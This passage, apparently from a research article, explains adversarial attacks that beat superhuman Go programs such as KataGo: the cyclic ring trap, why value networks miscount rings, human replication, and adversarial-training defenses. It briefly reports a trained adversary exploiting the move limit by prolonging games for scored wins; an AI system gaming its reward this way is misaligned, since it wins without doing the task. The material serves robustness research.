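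From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps. Captures that worked against 4,096 visits of search seemed to need at least three moves between the mistake and the capture, and many of the adversary's traps were shallower than this. The kos and stones in atari that had helped earlier may have become a handicap, because they tended to make the traps shallower. Towards the end of the run, which finished at 545 million steps, the adversary began to make deeper traps and win consistently against stronger search.

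This order makes sense given the curriculum. The adversary gained nothing from hiding the capture several moves deeper until the victim began to search. Shallow traps then stopped working, and deeper ones earned the reward.

### How weak the adversary is

The adversary plays ordinary Go like a beginner. Wang and colleagues ran it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, under the name Adversary0. It played more than 2,300 public games and had a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Kyu ranks count down from roughly 30 for a complete beginner to 1, followed by the stronger dan ranks.

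Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points according to *Human games*. He won comfortably, but by much less than the 250-plus points by which he beat the pass-adversary. The cyclic adversary evidently learned a little more ordinary Go than the pass-adversary did, perhaps because surrounding and capturing a group takes some skill.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair to the adversary, because its search still predicted replies as if its opponent were Latest without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the opponent would help much. They see little reason to expect the adversary's attack to work on people, since it transferred poorly even between KataGo networks.

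The attack also needs enough space on the board. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but against Latest at 8,192 visits it won only on boards of 12 by 12 and larger, the same boards on which it built rings. A lack of space for the three layers of stones explains this better than the adversary's having practiced less on small boards. Games on 9-by-9 and 12-by-12 boards each made up 4% of its training, yet it won at 12 by 12 and not at 9 by 9.

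### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs

Wang and colleagues then tried the adversary, without further training, on two other strong open-source Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo limited to 128 visits, so both are probably superhuman by the earlier estimate.

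These win rates are low, but a 17-kyu player would normally have no chance of winning even one such game. In a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers wrote that someone who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be rated among the world's top 250. The researcher also said that the adversary won its games against the two programs with the cyclic attack, so the wins were not unrelated flukes.

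The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies in these games, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo kept making moves it hadn't predicted. The low win rates therefore can't show that the two programs evaluate ring positions better than KataGo does. David Wu tested this more directly by giving selected ring positions to both programs and to MiniGo, another AlphaZero-style program. He reported in the same discussion that all three misjudged the positions very badly, as KataGo did. He thinks an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably win consistently too.

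The Chinese program Fine Art also has this weakness. The first evidence was a video of positions that Fine Art and another Chinese program, Golaxy, misjudged. The video did not show whether an opponent could reach such positions in a real game. Wang and colleagues report that people have since used the cyclic attack to beat Fine Art, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai. The project's summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), also lists Fine Art among the affected programs.

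### People who use the attack

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records, then played without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that had no connection to the researchers and was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he still captured a large group, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

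Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones, placed on the board before his first move, and won every time. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with a nine-stone handicap would win practically every game against any opponent, human or computer. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had an inner group in place by move 38 and had surrounded the program's stones by move 141. His encirclement had many gaps, and the program could easily have made its stones safe or captured important white ones. It did neither, and resigned after losing the group at move 227.

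Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The KataGo network in that game was a newer one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and *Human games* describes the network as at least as strong as Latest. In a longer series against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains how strong amateurs can carry out the attack. The player makes a small group, with barely enough room to live, in the opponent's territory and lets the program surround it. Meanwhile, the player loosely surrounds the program's surrounding stones, then starts to take away their liberties. According to the post, the player needn't worry if the race looks impossible to win on a normal count, because the program will often play elsewhere when it should be defending. In the author's view, most readers would still fail, because Pelrine is roughly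 a 6-dan amateur and the method assumes good basic skills.

People carry out the attack somewhat differently from the adversary. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *even superhuman go ais have surprising failure modes* noticed that human attackers, once they are winning, almost always close off every way for the program to fight back. They do this better than the adversary, which let four rings escape in the ten lost games described above. But the commenter found most people less reliable at setting up the ring, because they haven't practiced enough to know how to stop a particular program from interfering by accident.

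The human wins are evidence that the attack relies on a general plan. Pelrine carried out that plan differently from the adversary and still won, even against a different program with nine extra stones. Nobody could have done this from memory if the attack had depended on one exact sequence of moves or a delicate arrangement of stones.

### Are these programs superhuman?

The same LessWrong post started an argument about what "superhuman" means. Its original title claimed that Go had been "unsolved". Readers objected that Go had never been solved, because a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known. The author changed the title to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs.

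One commenter also found the original title misleading because people were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found using 7–14% of KataGo's own training computation. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that if a computer found a flaw in a favorite opening of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, we would still say that the person who used it to win had beaten Carlsen. The commenter answered that this would be much less clear if the person had trained against a perfect simulation of Carlsen through millions of queries.

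The source of a player's knowledge doesn't change the result of the game. But Carlsen would stop playing an opening after losing with it once or twice, while JBXKata005 fell for the same plan in game after game. This makes the program look worse than a human champion, but it also makes the comparison unequal. Nobody can freeze a champion and train against a copy for a million games, so we don't know how exploitable the best human players would be under the same conditions.

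In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave says that his team now uses the narrower phrase "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wu's wording fits the evidence best. Even top professionals almost never beat these programs in ordinary play, but a beginner would handle some ring positions better than KataGo does with a billion visits. A rating measures average results, so it doesn't measure a weakness that ordinary opponents almost never reach.

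### Other known weaknesses, and chess

Go programs had known blind spots before the cyclic attack. A common one involves the ladder, a chase that beginners learn early. At each step, the fleeing player has only one move that keeps the stones alive, and the attacker has only one that continues the chase. The pattern repeats diagonally across the board until the fleeing stones hit the edge or enemy stones and die, or reach friendly stones and escape. The result can therefore depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Programs sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of search visits. KataGo avoids this by giving its network the results of a hand-written ladder calculation as an input.

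Programs also occasionally miss that a very large group can be captured within a move or two. KataGo's developers made this error less common by giving the network the liberty counts directly. Wang and colleagues consider the cyclic weakness more serious than these earlier problems because it affects top programs even when they use a lot of search, and because exploiting it wins consistently and doesn't require an exact sequence of moves. They also had no hand-written fix ready, since they discovered the weakness only through the attack.

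Wang and colleagues give one more example, in a position they built by hand. Black has several disconnected columns of stones and can win by joining them to capture a large white group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect those two. This is easy for a person, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because Black must answer correctly every time over a long series of moves. No opponent could be expected to bring about such a position in a real game, so no adversarial policy exploits this weakness.

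It is still unclear whether leading programs for other board games have a weakness like the cyclic one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable and suggest trying their attack on other games.

The closest recent evidence from chess comes from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the AlphaZero style. It examines "forgotten" puzzles, where the network's final output is wrong although an earlier layer points towards the right move. The network learns to copy its search, so these errors might occur because the search also prefers a different move from the puzzle's solution. To check this, the researchers ran the training search on each puzzle. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the second-to-last layer was closer to the search's result than the final layer was, so the final layer had usually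 moved away from its training target.

The full program solved the forgotten puzzles with enough search, but it needed less search when the researchers took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. Similarly, KataGo recovered in eight of the ten positions at 500,000 visits. But the puzzles are fixed positions, and no opponent had learned to steer the game towards them or to make their solutions require deeper search. They show that a strong chess network can make mistakes that search has to correct, but not that a weak player can beat the full program.

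## Why the Go networks misjudge cyclic groups

The cyclic attack relies on one large error by KataGo's value head, which rates a doomed ring as safe. KataGo's predicted chance of winning often stays above 99% until a move or so before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured this error with the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A 50% prediction scores 0.69, while a 99% prediction scores 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average cross-entropy loss was higher than in self-play for most of the game and came close to the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. KataGo can play on for a long time after losing the ring, so this timing fits with KataGo detecting the danger very late.

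KataGo made these predictions with 4,096 visits per move, so search had not corrected them either.

### Why search repeats the error

Search helps most when the value head makes different mistakes in different positions. Suppose its error at position $i$ in the tree is $b + e_i$, where $b$ is the same everywhere and $e_i$ varies at random around zero. The average error over $n$ positions is

$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i.$$

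If the random errors are independent and typically about 0.2 in size, averaging 400 of them reduces their contribution to about 0.01 but leaves $b$ unchanged.

In a cyclic game, the ring is already on the board when the search starts, so it is in almost every position the search reaches. The value head makes the same mistake in each of these positions. If it gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning a game that is already lost, $b$ is 0.99, and averaging over more such positions doesn't change it. Lines that run almost to the capture would correct the average, but the policy head probably makes them rarer, because it learned to copy searches that relied on the same kind of evaluation.

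### Counting around a ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks the networks learned a way of judging groups that fails when a group forms a ring. In *Ars Technica article about go*, the forum user luigi quotes Wu's explanation, which Wu calls an oversimplification. In this account, the network starts at one point in a group and moves along it in every direction, adding up eyes or liberties until it reaches the end. If it counts two eyes or plenty of liberties, it treats the group as safe. A large ring has no end, so the network keeps going around and counts the same eyes and liberties again.

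The trapped ring from the previous section shows the effect. In the second position below, a white stone replaces the middle black stone of the bottom row:

```
   closed ring              broken ring

. O O O O O O O .        . O O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X X O        O X X X X X X X O
O X . O O O . X O        O X . O O O . X O
O X O O . O O X O        O X O O . O O X O
O X O O O O O X O        O X O O O O O X O
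O X X X X X X X O        O X X X O X X X O
. O O O O O O O .        . O O O O O O O .
```

Black has two liberties in both positions and loses all the stones whoever moves first. The final score is the same too. Now start at the middle stone of the top row, walk along the black stones in both directions, and add one each time the walk passes a stone directly above a liberty:

| Steps in each direction | Count on the broken ring | Count on the closed ring |
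|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 | 2 | 8 |
| 60 | 2 | 12 |

On the broken ring, both walks stop at the white stone and the count is right. On the closed ring, the count grows by four with every lap. A correct method has to track which stones it has already visited, which makes it harder to learn. A network has a fixed number of layers, so its count would stop growing, but it could still be far too high.

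Wu says the networks have no trouble with small loops, such as the stones around a single eye. He estimates that the faulty method works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games. Even where it should fail, it is sometimes right by luck, because the ring really is alive. One such shape, which Go players call a two-headed dragon, lives on eyes that would normally be false, meaning that the opponent could cut off some of the surrounding stones and destroy the eye. On a ring, those stones are still connected the other way around. Wu had seen the error in tests of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo a couple of years before anyone trained a program to exploit it.

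KataGo doesn't have to work out that the ring described above has two liberties, because its inputs already include liberty counts. Wu's comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an interpretability study of Leela Zero, suggest that the network might instead misjudge how many moves it would really take to capture the group. He expects the networks to estimate something closer to this number, which the inputs don't include. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture, for instance, if the opponent first has to connect some stones to approach safely.

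Wu thinks miscounted eyes are an even more promising explanation than miscounted liberties, because his own tests suggest that the networks overcount eyes too. This would also explain KataGo's high confidence that the ring is alive. In the training games, a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive, whatever surrounds it, but a group with many liberties may still die if it has no eyes and all its neighbors are safe. Counting one eye twice would therefore strongly favor a prediction that the ring is alive, while counting too many liberties might leave the prediction less certain.

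A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved* doubted that this could fully explain the failure, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one, so the ring must be the cause.

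His reply is convincing about the ring, but it doesn't establish how the network counts. A network that treated everything inside a closed wall as belonging to the wall's owner would also go wrong just when the ring closed. Wang and colleagues also show KataGo misjudging a ring with one stone missing, where a literal walk would stop at the gap. They suspect that the network still treats this shape as a ring, which is plausible because strong players also think of stones as connected when the opponent has no good way to separate them. If so, "connected" in Wu's explanation has to mean something looser than it does in the rules of Go.

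### Positions that differ by a stone or two

Wang and colleagues tested the role of the ring with pairs of positions like the two above. They built one pair by hand, swapping the colors of two adjacent stones to break the ring. The swap did not change the score, any group's liberties, the best next moves, or which groups were alive or dead. They made another pair from a human's game against KataGo by changing the color of one stone, which altered the score by at most one point. The ring was dead in both pairs, but many KataGo networks evaluated the closed and broken versions very differently.

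Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a similar pair of positions on an 11-by-11 board in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They ran their own program with 512 visits and averaged ten trials. Black is winning in the position with the ring, but the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate was 1.7%, which is about right. With 2,048 visits, the program correctly favored Black in the ring position too, giving White a 6.5% chance.

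These pairs rule out several simpler explanations. The board is equally crowded in both versions and the groups are about the same size, so a general difficulty with big groups or long races should affect both. Comparing the pairs doesn't show which mistake a closed ring might trigger, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared nine KataGo networks from successive stages of training, with Latest in the middle. The last two had trained partly on cyclic positions and judged some of them better than the earlier networks did. Given the ring position from the human game, all nine produced similar internal values up to about layer 11. After that, the newest network's values diverged from Latest's, slowly at first and most clearly from about layer 21.

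Layer 26 has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. The difference between Latest and the newest network was concentrated in two or three of these channels, where it extended across the entire board. The same channels changed when the researchers used only Latest and broke the ring.

They then tried two more pairs. In one, the ring was alive, and moving a stone by one space opened it. The same channels changed again, but less, perhaps because the group was safe with or without the ring. In the other, the ring was broken in both versions and the altered stone didn't affect the game. The channels showed nothing unusual, so they don't respond to every small change on the board.

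The networks already differ several layers before layer 26, so Wang and colleagues warn that these channels may not be the root cause. The mistake might arise in an earlier layer and show up most strongly at layer 26. The researchers also only observed the channels, and they suggest intervening on them in future work to test whether the channels drive the evaluation.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports such interventions for ladders rather than cyclic groups. The researchers replaced some of Leela Zero's internal values and measured how its output changed. One channel, very early in the network, was overwhelmingly important for detecting stones that let a fleeing group escape from a ladder. The researchers chose Leela Zero because KataGo receives ladder information as an input and so has less to compute.

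The same approach could test Wu's explanation. A researcher would look for internal values that track a group's eyes, check whether they are too high on a closed ring, and then lower them to see whether the program then evaluates the group as in danger. The last step is essential because an accurate eye count somewhere in KataGo's network would not guarantee that the value head uses it. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a study of language models that play Go, similarly points out that a model may not apply a concept properly in its moves even if researchers can decode it from the model's internal values.

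### Convolutional networks and transformers

Another possible cause is the type of network. A convolutional layer usually combines information only from a three-by-three window around each point, so information must pass through 18 such layers to cross a full-size board. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that this reliance on local patterns is the main reason AlphaZero-style programs struggle with rings and ladders.

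Latest has 40 blocks of layers and also pools information from the whole board, so distance alone can't be the problem. But a local method, such as Wu's count, might still be the easiest for a network built from local steps to learn.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolutions cause the weakness by building a Go program around a vision transformer that processes the board in patches of two points by two. The program kept KataGo's inputs and output layers. It trained only on games against itself, so it can't have learned the weakness by imitating KataGo.

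The program was strong enough for a fair test. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3,877), and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the program beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang and split two games with the 4-dan professional Ryan Li.

The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. A beginner-level player should have won none, even though 512 visits is well below the program's strongest settings. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary mostly stayed near the edges and let the program fill the center with a huge ring. Kellin Pelrine also beat the program by hand at this setting, and found it the easiest to beat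 of the defended programs he tried.

The adversary had already been trained against KataGo, and training it further to attack the transformer took 409 GPU-days, about 73% as much compute as training the transformer itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about how little compute an attacker would need to beat a transformer, but it does show that a strong program can have the cyclic weakness without a convolutional backbone.

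As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with similar settings. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network very often, so it wasn't exploiting a peculiarity of transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues suggest that transformers may therefore be slightly more robust at equal strength.

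They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem. Their program had only 16 layers, which might be too few to analyze a large ring. If so, it should do better on smaller boards, where rings are shorter. But it still lost to the adversary on 13-by-13 boards and misjudged the ring on the 11-by-11 board described above, so a few extra layers would probably not be enough.

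Ju and colleagues got more encouraging results from a hybrid that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They compared it with a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks, using 24 of the cyclic adversary's games. The hybrid's mean squared error on ring positions was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network, and its estimated probability of being successfully attacked was 23.91%, compared with 70.44%. The hybrid also recognized ladders more accurately (80.01% versus 59.15%).

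Architecture clearly makes some difference, but Ju and colleagues tested the hybrid on existing positions, from those 24 games the adversary had played against KataGo. The vision transformer also did well against the original adversary, but lost most of its games once the adversary had trained against it. A new adversary trained against the hybrid might also beat it most of the time.

KataGo itself moved to transformers in 2026, but that doesn't settle whether the architecture causes the misjudgment. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights since the change. This is only a general impression, and complicated fights are not the same as cyclic groups. KataGo's recent networks have also trained on cyclic positions, so any better judgment of cyclic groups could come from that training rather than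 the architecture.

### Self-play and missing examples

With convolutions ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate. A program that plays only against itself may get stuck with a way of judging groups that fails badly on cyclic ones.

This is compatible with Wu's account of what the network might be computing, since self-play would explain why training never corrected the error. Self-play could even reinforce it. Suppose Black has a ring that White could capture. If White's network also rates the ring as safe, White will probably play elsewhere. The ring survives, Black wins, and the result trains the value head to repeat the mistaken evaluation.

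The changes seen during training are consistent with this explanation. Tseng and colleagues tested both the transformer and the convolutional control at many stages of training, and found that vulnerability to the cyclic adversaries appeared early and grew as further training made the programs stronger. However, a low loss rate early in training doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because unnecessary defensive moves may have protected KataGo's early networks.

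In a parallel case, Ryan Li won his first game against the transformer after playing the flying dagger, an opening pattern that KataGo's developers had to add to its training by hand. Tseng and colleagues didn't have those added positions, and their program apparently developed the weakness that KataGo once had. When Li agreed to avoid the pattern, the program won. This is only one game, but it suggests that self-play can repeatedly miss the same rare positions, even with a different kind of network.

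The evidence that self-play causes the weakness still comes largely from ruling out other explanations. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, KataGo and the transformer all learned in the AlphaZero style, so comparing them can't show whether a different training method would produce the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that it comes from deep learning more generally.

To save computation, Ju and colleagues trained their full-size-board networks on a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. The attack still had an estimated 70.44% chance of succeeding against the convolutional network. The network was small and the test covered only 24 games, but self-play evidently isn't necessary for the error. Wu says that large rings are rare in professional games as well. The underlying problem could therefore be a shortage of examples, and self-play may be just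 one cause of that shortage.

Separating the two would require changing how often rings appear in training without changing the rest of the training. luigi suggests also training KataGo on toroidal Go, a variant in which opposite edges of the board join and groups close on themselves more often. If KataGo then judged rings correctly on an ordinary board, even against a newly trained adversary, that would be good evidence that self-play works well enough when the game produces the right examples.

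## Defenses and how far they hold

KataGo's developers began training the program against the cyclic attack in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later tested that defense and built two of their own. One was nine rounds of training against new adversaries, and the other was the vision transformer, which lost to a retrained cyclic adversary. The researchers had reasons to expect success. Go programs are far stronger than people, opponents can only make legal moves, and playing well in a zero-sum game does not inherently conflict with being hard to exploit. The cyclic attack was also a clear target, since anyone who understands it can teach a novice to defend against it.

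### Three measures of robustness

A program that beats every known adversary may still lose to a new one, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways that don't refer to any particular attack.

A program is *human-robust* if it never loses through a blunder that a competent person would have avoided. It fails if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its moves to a player of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The observer picks the moments because the player might not know when the program is about to go wrong. "Intentionally" excludes beginners who accidentally save a group by capturing stones that were already dead. The definition also has to specify a set of opponents. Otherwise, every program would fail against an otherwise unbeatable opponent designed to resign whenever it detected human help.

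*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of training a successful attacker. For a victim $\pi$, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\,C(\pi_\alpha) : \pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\},$$

where $C(\pi_\alpha)$ is the computation needed to train the adversary $\pi_\alpha$, which may use no more computation per move than the victim. At $p = 0.1$, for example, this is the cost of the cheapest adversary that wins 90% of games. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on this cost. Another upper limit, at $p = 0.5$, is the cost of training the victim itself, because a program wins half its games against a copy of itself. An attacker who has the victim's weights gets that copy for free, so the measure is informative at this level only if the attacker lacks them.

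*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with the victim's improvement against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. If extra search helps much less against the adversary, search is an inefficient way to correct the victim's mistakes.

None of the defended programs is human-robust. In the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, an amateur could capture the adversary's inner group before losing the ring.

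### Training KataGo on ring positions

KataGo's own defense is to start a small share of self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board. KataGo plays both sides, and if its search finds the capture, the network gets an example that ordinary self-play lacks. The share of these games was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of ring. David Wu reported that the networks' judgment of many ring positions changed dramatically within about two months.

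The original adversary soon began losing most games. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games even without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, it won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It won seven of 40 at 100,000 visits, though with so few games the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%. The attack still used a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side instead of the corner.

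Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise with two later networks:

| KataGo network | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest (2022, undefended) | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
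| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(Tseng and colleagues estimate that Latest cost about 21,700 GPU-days to train, more than Wang and colleagues assumed, so the original adversary's share is 10% here instead of 14%.)

The researchers trained the "continuous" adversary over several months, repeatedly replacing its victim with a newer KataGo network. The final victim, from December 2023, had received about 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May network. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time it played this final network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary had to specialize to win consistently because the defense had left fewer weaknesses to exploit.

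In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained the "big" adversary, which makes a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

The win rates of 47%, 65% and 75% at 4,096 visits each come from a different attack, so they don't show that KataGo became easier to beat. The big adversary also won more often than the continuous one against the December network, with 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. Luck in training probably contributed to this difference. The continuous adversary had 1,098 GPU-days of additional training and the big one only 293, but it may have settled early on a narrow attack that was difficult to improve.

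The shares in the table include the compute that went into the earlier adversaries that each new one started from. That is appropriate for an attacker starting from nothing, but somebody who already had the retrained 2023 adversary would have needed only those 293 GPU-days to produce the big adversary, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

People can also beat the defended network. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes how Kellin Pelrine copied both attacks by hand against the December network. The continuous adversary's attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He succeeded by making a threat that also cut off the ring's tail, which made the dangerous move look like an ordinary, valuable capture. The big adversary's attack worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Near the end, KataGo could have saved its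 ring by forcing a seki, which would have given it time to capture one of the surrounding groups, but it played elsewhere.

### The gift attack

The researchers trained another adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. The new adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rule against repeating a board position stops it from undoing the damage.

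In this invented position on the bottom edge, the adversary is Black (X) and KataGo is White (O). Suppose that Black's group has one eye elsewhere and will die unless it makes a second one here:

```
X X X O O
X . O . O
```

White can prevent that by playing on the right-hand empty point, which connects the single white stone to its neighbors. In the gift attack, White plays on the left-hand point instead. The two white stones now have one liberty, and Black captures both:

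```
X X X O O
X . . X O
```

Black's new stone has only one liberty, so White would like to capture it by playing to its left. This would recreate the first position exactly, and positional superko forbids it. (The ordinary ko rule would allow the capture, because Black has just taken two stones, not one.) White has to play elsewhere first. Unless that move makes a threat that Black must answer, Black connects and has a second eye:

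```
X X X O O
X . X X O
```

In one of the sample games in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it began offering two stones, when giving them up was still harmless. At move 344 the gift saved a large group that should have died, and another gift at move 366 lost KataGo the game.

The gift adversary, trained with 6% of KataGo's training compute, won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits. KataGo's mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a search can find it fairly easily, whereas an adversary can hide the capture of a ring much further ahead. Pelrine managed the gift attack against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what happens next, which is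 hard for a person to arrange.

The error is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules and its inputs mark the moves that superko forbids. The gift wouldn't help White even if the rule didn't apply. Wu found that the network's raw outputs for these positions hardly depended on which superko rule was in force. He thinks the network has overgeneralized from ordinary games, where similar shapes occur fairly often and the rule almost never matters.

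The gift adversary won no games against Latest or the vision transformer, even when they used only four visits. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the adversary's positions, so the weakness was not new. The adversary had apparently learned to set up the trap against only one network. After Wu added these positions to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

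During training, the gift adversary also learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it could win from positions it would have lost if play had continued. At one stage, 59% of training games ended at the move limit. Counting these games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and penalizing them more than any ordinary loss eliminated them.

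### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Hand-written positions protect a program only against attacks that someone has already noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to automate the process by training a victim and an adversary in turn. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research institute behind the project, notes that the cycle starts with a KataGo network that has had no adversarial training. That network is Latest, and its first opponent is the original cyclic adversary. Each round has two steps:

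1. The victim trains against a frozen copy of the newest adversary in 18% of its games and plays itself in the rest. Training stops when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
2. The researchers freeze the improved victim and train the adversary further against it, again with a curriculum of increasing search. Training stops when the adversary wins most games at a chosen search budget, or when the compute runs out.

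The self-play games keep the victim good at ordinary Go. They supply about 90% of its policy training data, because the victim learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves in games against the adversary. In preliminary tests, using much less self-play often made the victim noticeably weaker.

Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on. It could also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, since their games were still in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even against opponents that play ordinary Go like beginners, and every victim remained vulnerable when it used very little search.

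The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against victims with 16 or more visits, so these victims seemed well defended. But the ninth adversary beat all of them, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably become stuck on mediocre versions of the attack, and two had also trained only briefly, so their failures were weak evidence of a good defense.

The researchers tested the final victim against the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against. The adversary won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. Counting all the training that led up to each, the adversary used 26% as much compute as the victim. The last round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, about 3.6% of the victim's total.

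All nine adversaries attack a ring, but they vary what is inside it and how it forms. The second adversary fills the ring with a very large group. The fourth, fifth and sixth stake out their own territory and let the victim invade it, which cuts off the inner group and completes the ring. The seventh and eighth put kos inside. The ninth's inner group is a diamond of four stones, close to the smallest possible. A human player who knew how to counter one of these attacks could almost certainly counter them all.

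The final victim also plays ordinary Go slightly worse than Latest. Its estimated rating at 4,096 visits is 107 points lower, and Latest wins 66% of games between them. Training for robustness may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to simplify their code.

### New adversaries against the final victim

The ninth adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the victim, an advantage that an outsider would probably lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries with access only to the final version.

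The "atari" adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It had used less than 5% as much compute as the victim. It also learned to use a ring, but it builds part of the ring from bamboo joints, a common shape made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them:

```
X . X
X . X
```

If White plays in the gap, Black can play on the other empty point and keep the two sides connected, which is normally the right response. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which the adversary spent over 100 moves enclosing such a ring and then threatened to split the joints. The victim connected them one by one, but each connection used up one of the ring's liberties, and the last one let the adversary capture the whole ring. The adversary left many of its own stones in atari throughout the game, and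 the victim could have saved the ring by capturing some of them.

The "stall" adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and, after only 211 more GPU-days of training, won 91% of games at 512 visits. It passes several times at the start. A victim playing White could pass too and win immediately on komi, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. Turning the setting off stops the adversary from winning as Black. Tseng and colleagues think they would have found another cyclic attack if they had trained with the setting off.

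Both adversaries still won more than half of their games with 64 visits against a victim limited to 512, so they didn't need to search more than the victim to win.

Both attacks mostly fail against deeper search. At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won 4% of games and the stall adversary 5%, and training had stopped raising their win rates. These results are the best evidence that iterated training helped, because the original adversary quickly learned to beat Latest at high search once it could do so at low search.

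This result doesn't rule out an outsider beating the final victim at 4,096 visits. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search, and longer training might have produced a similar jump here. The ninth adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that such attacks exist, but it is unknown how much compute it would take to find one without access to the earlier victims.

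### The cost of attacking and defending

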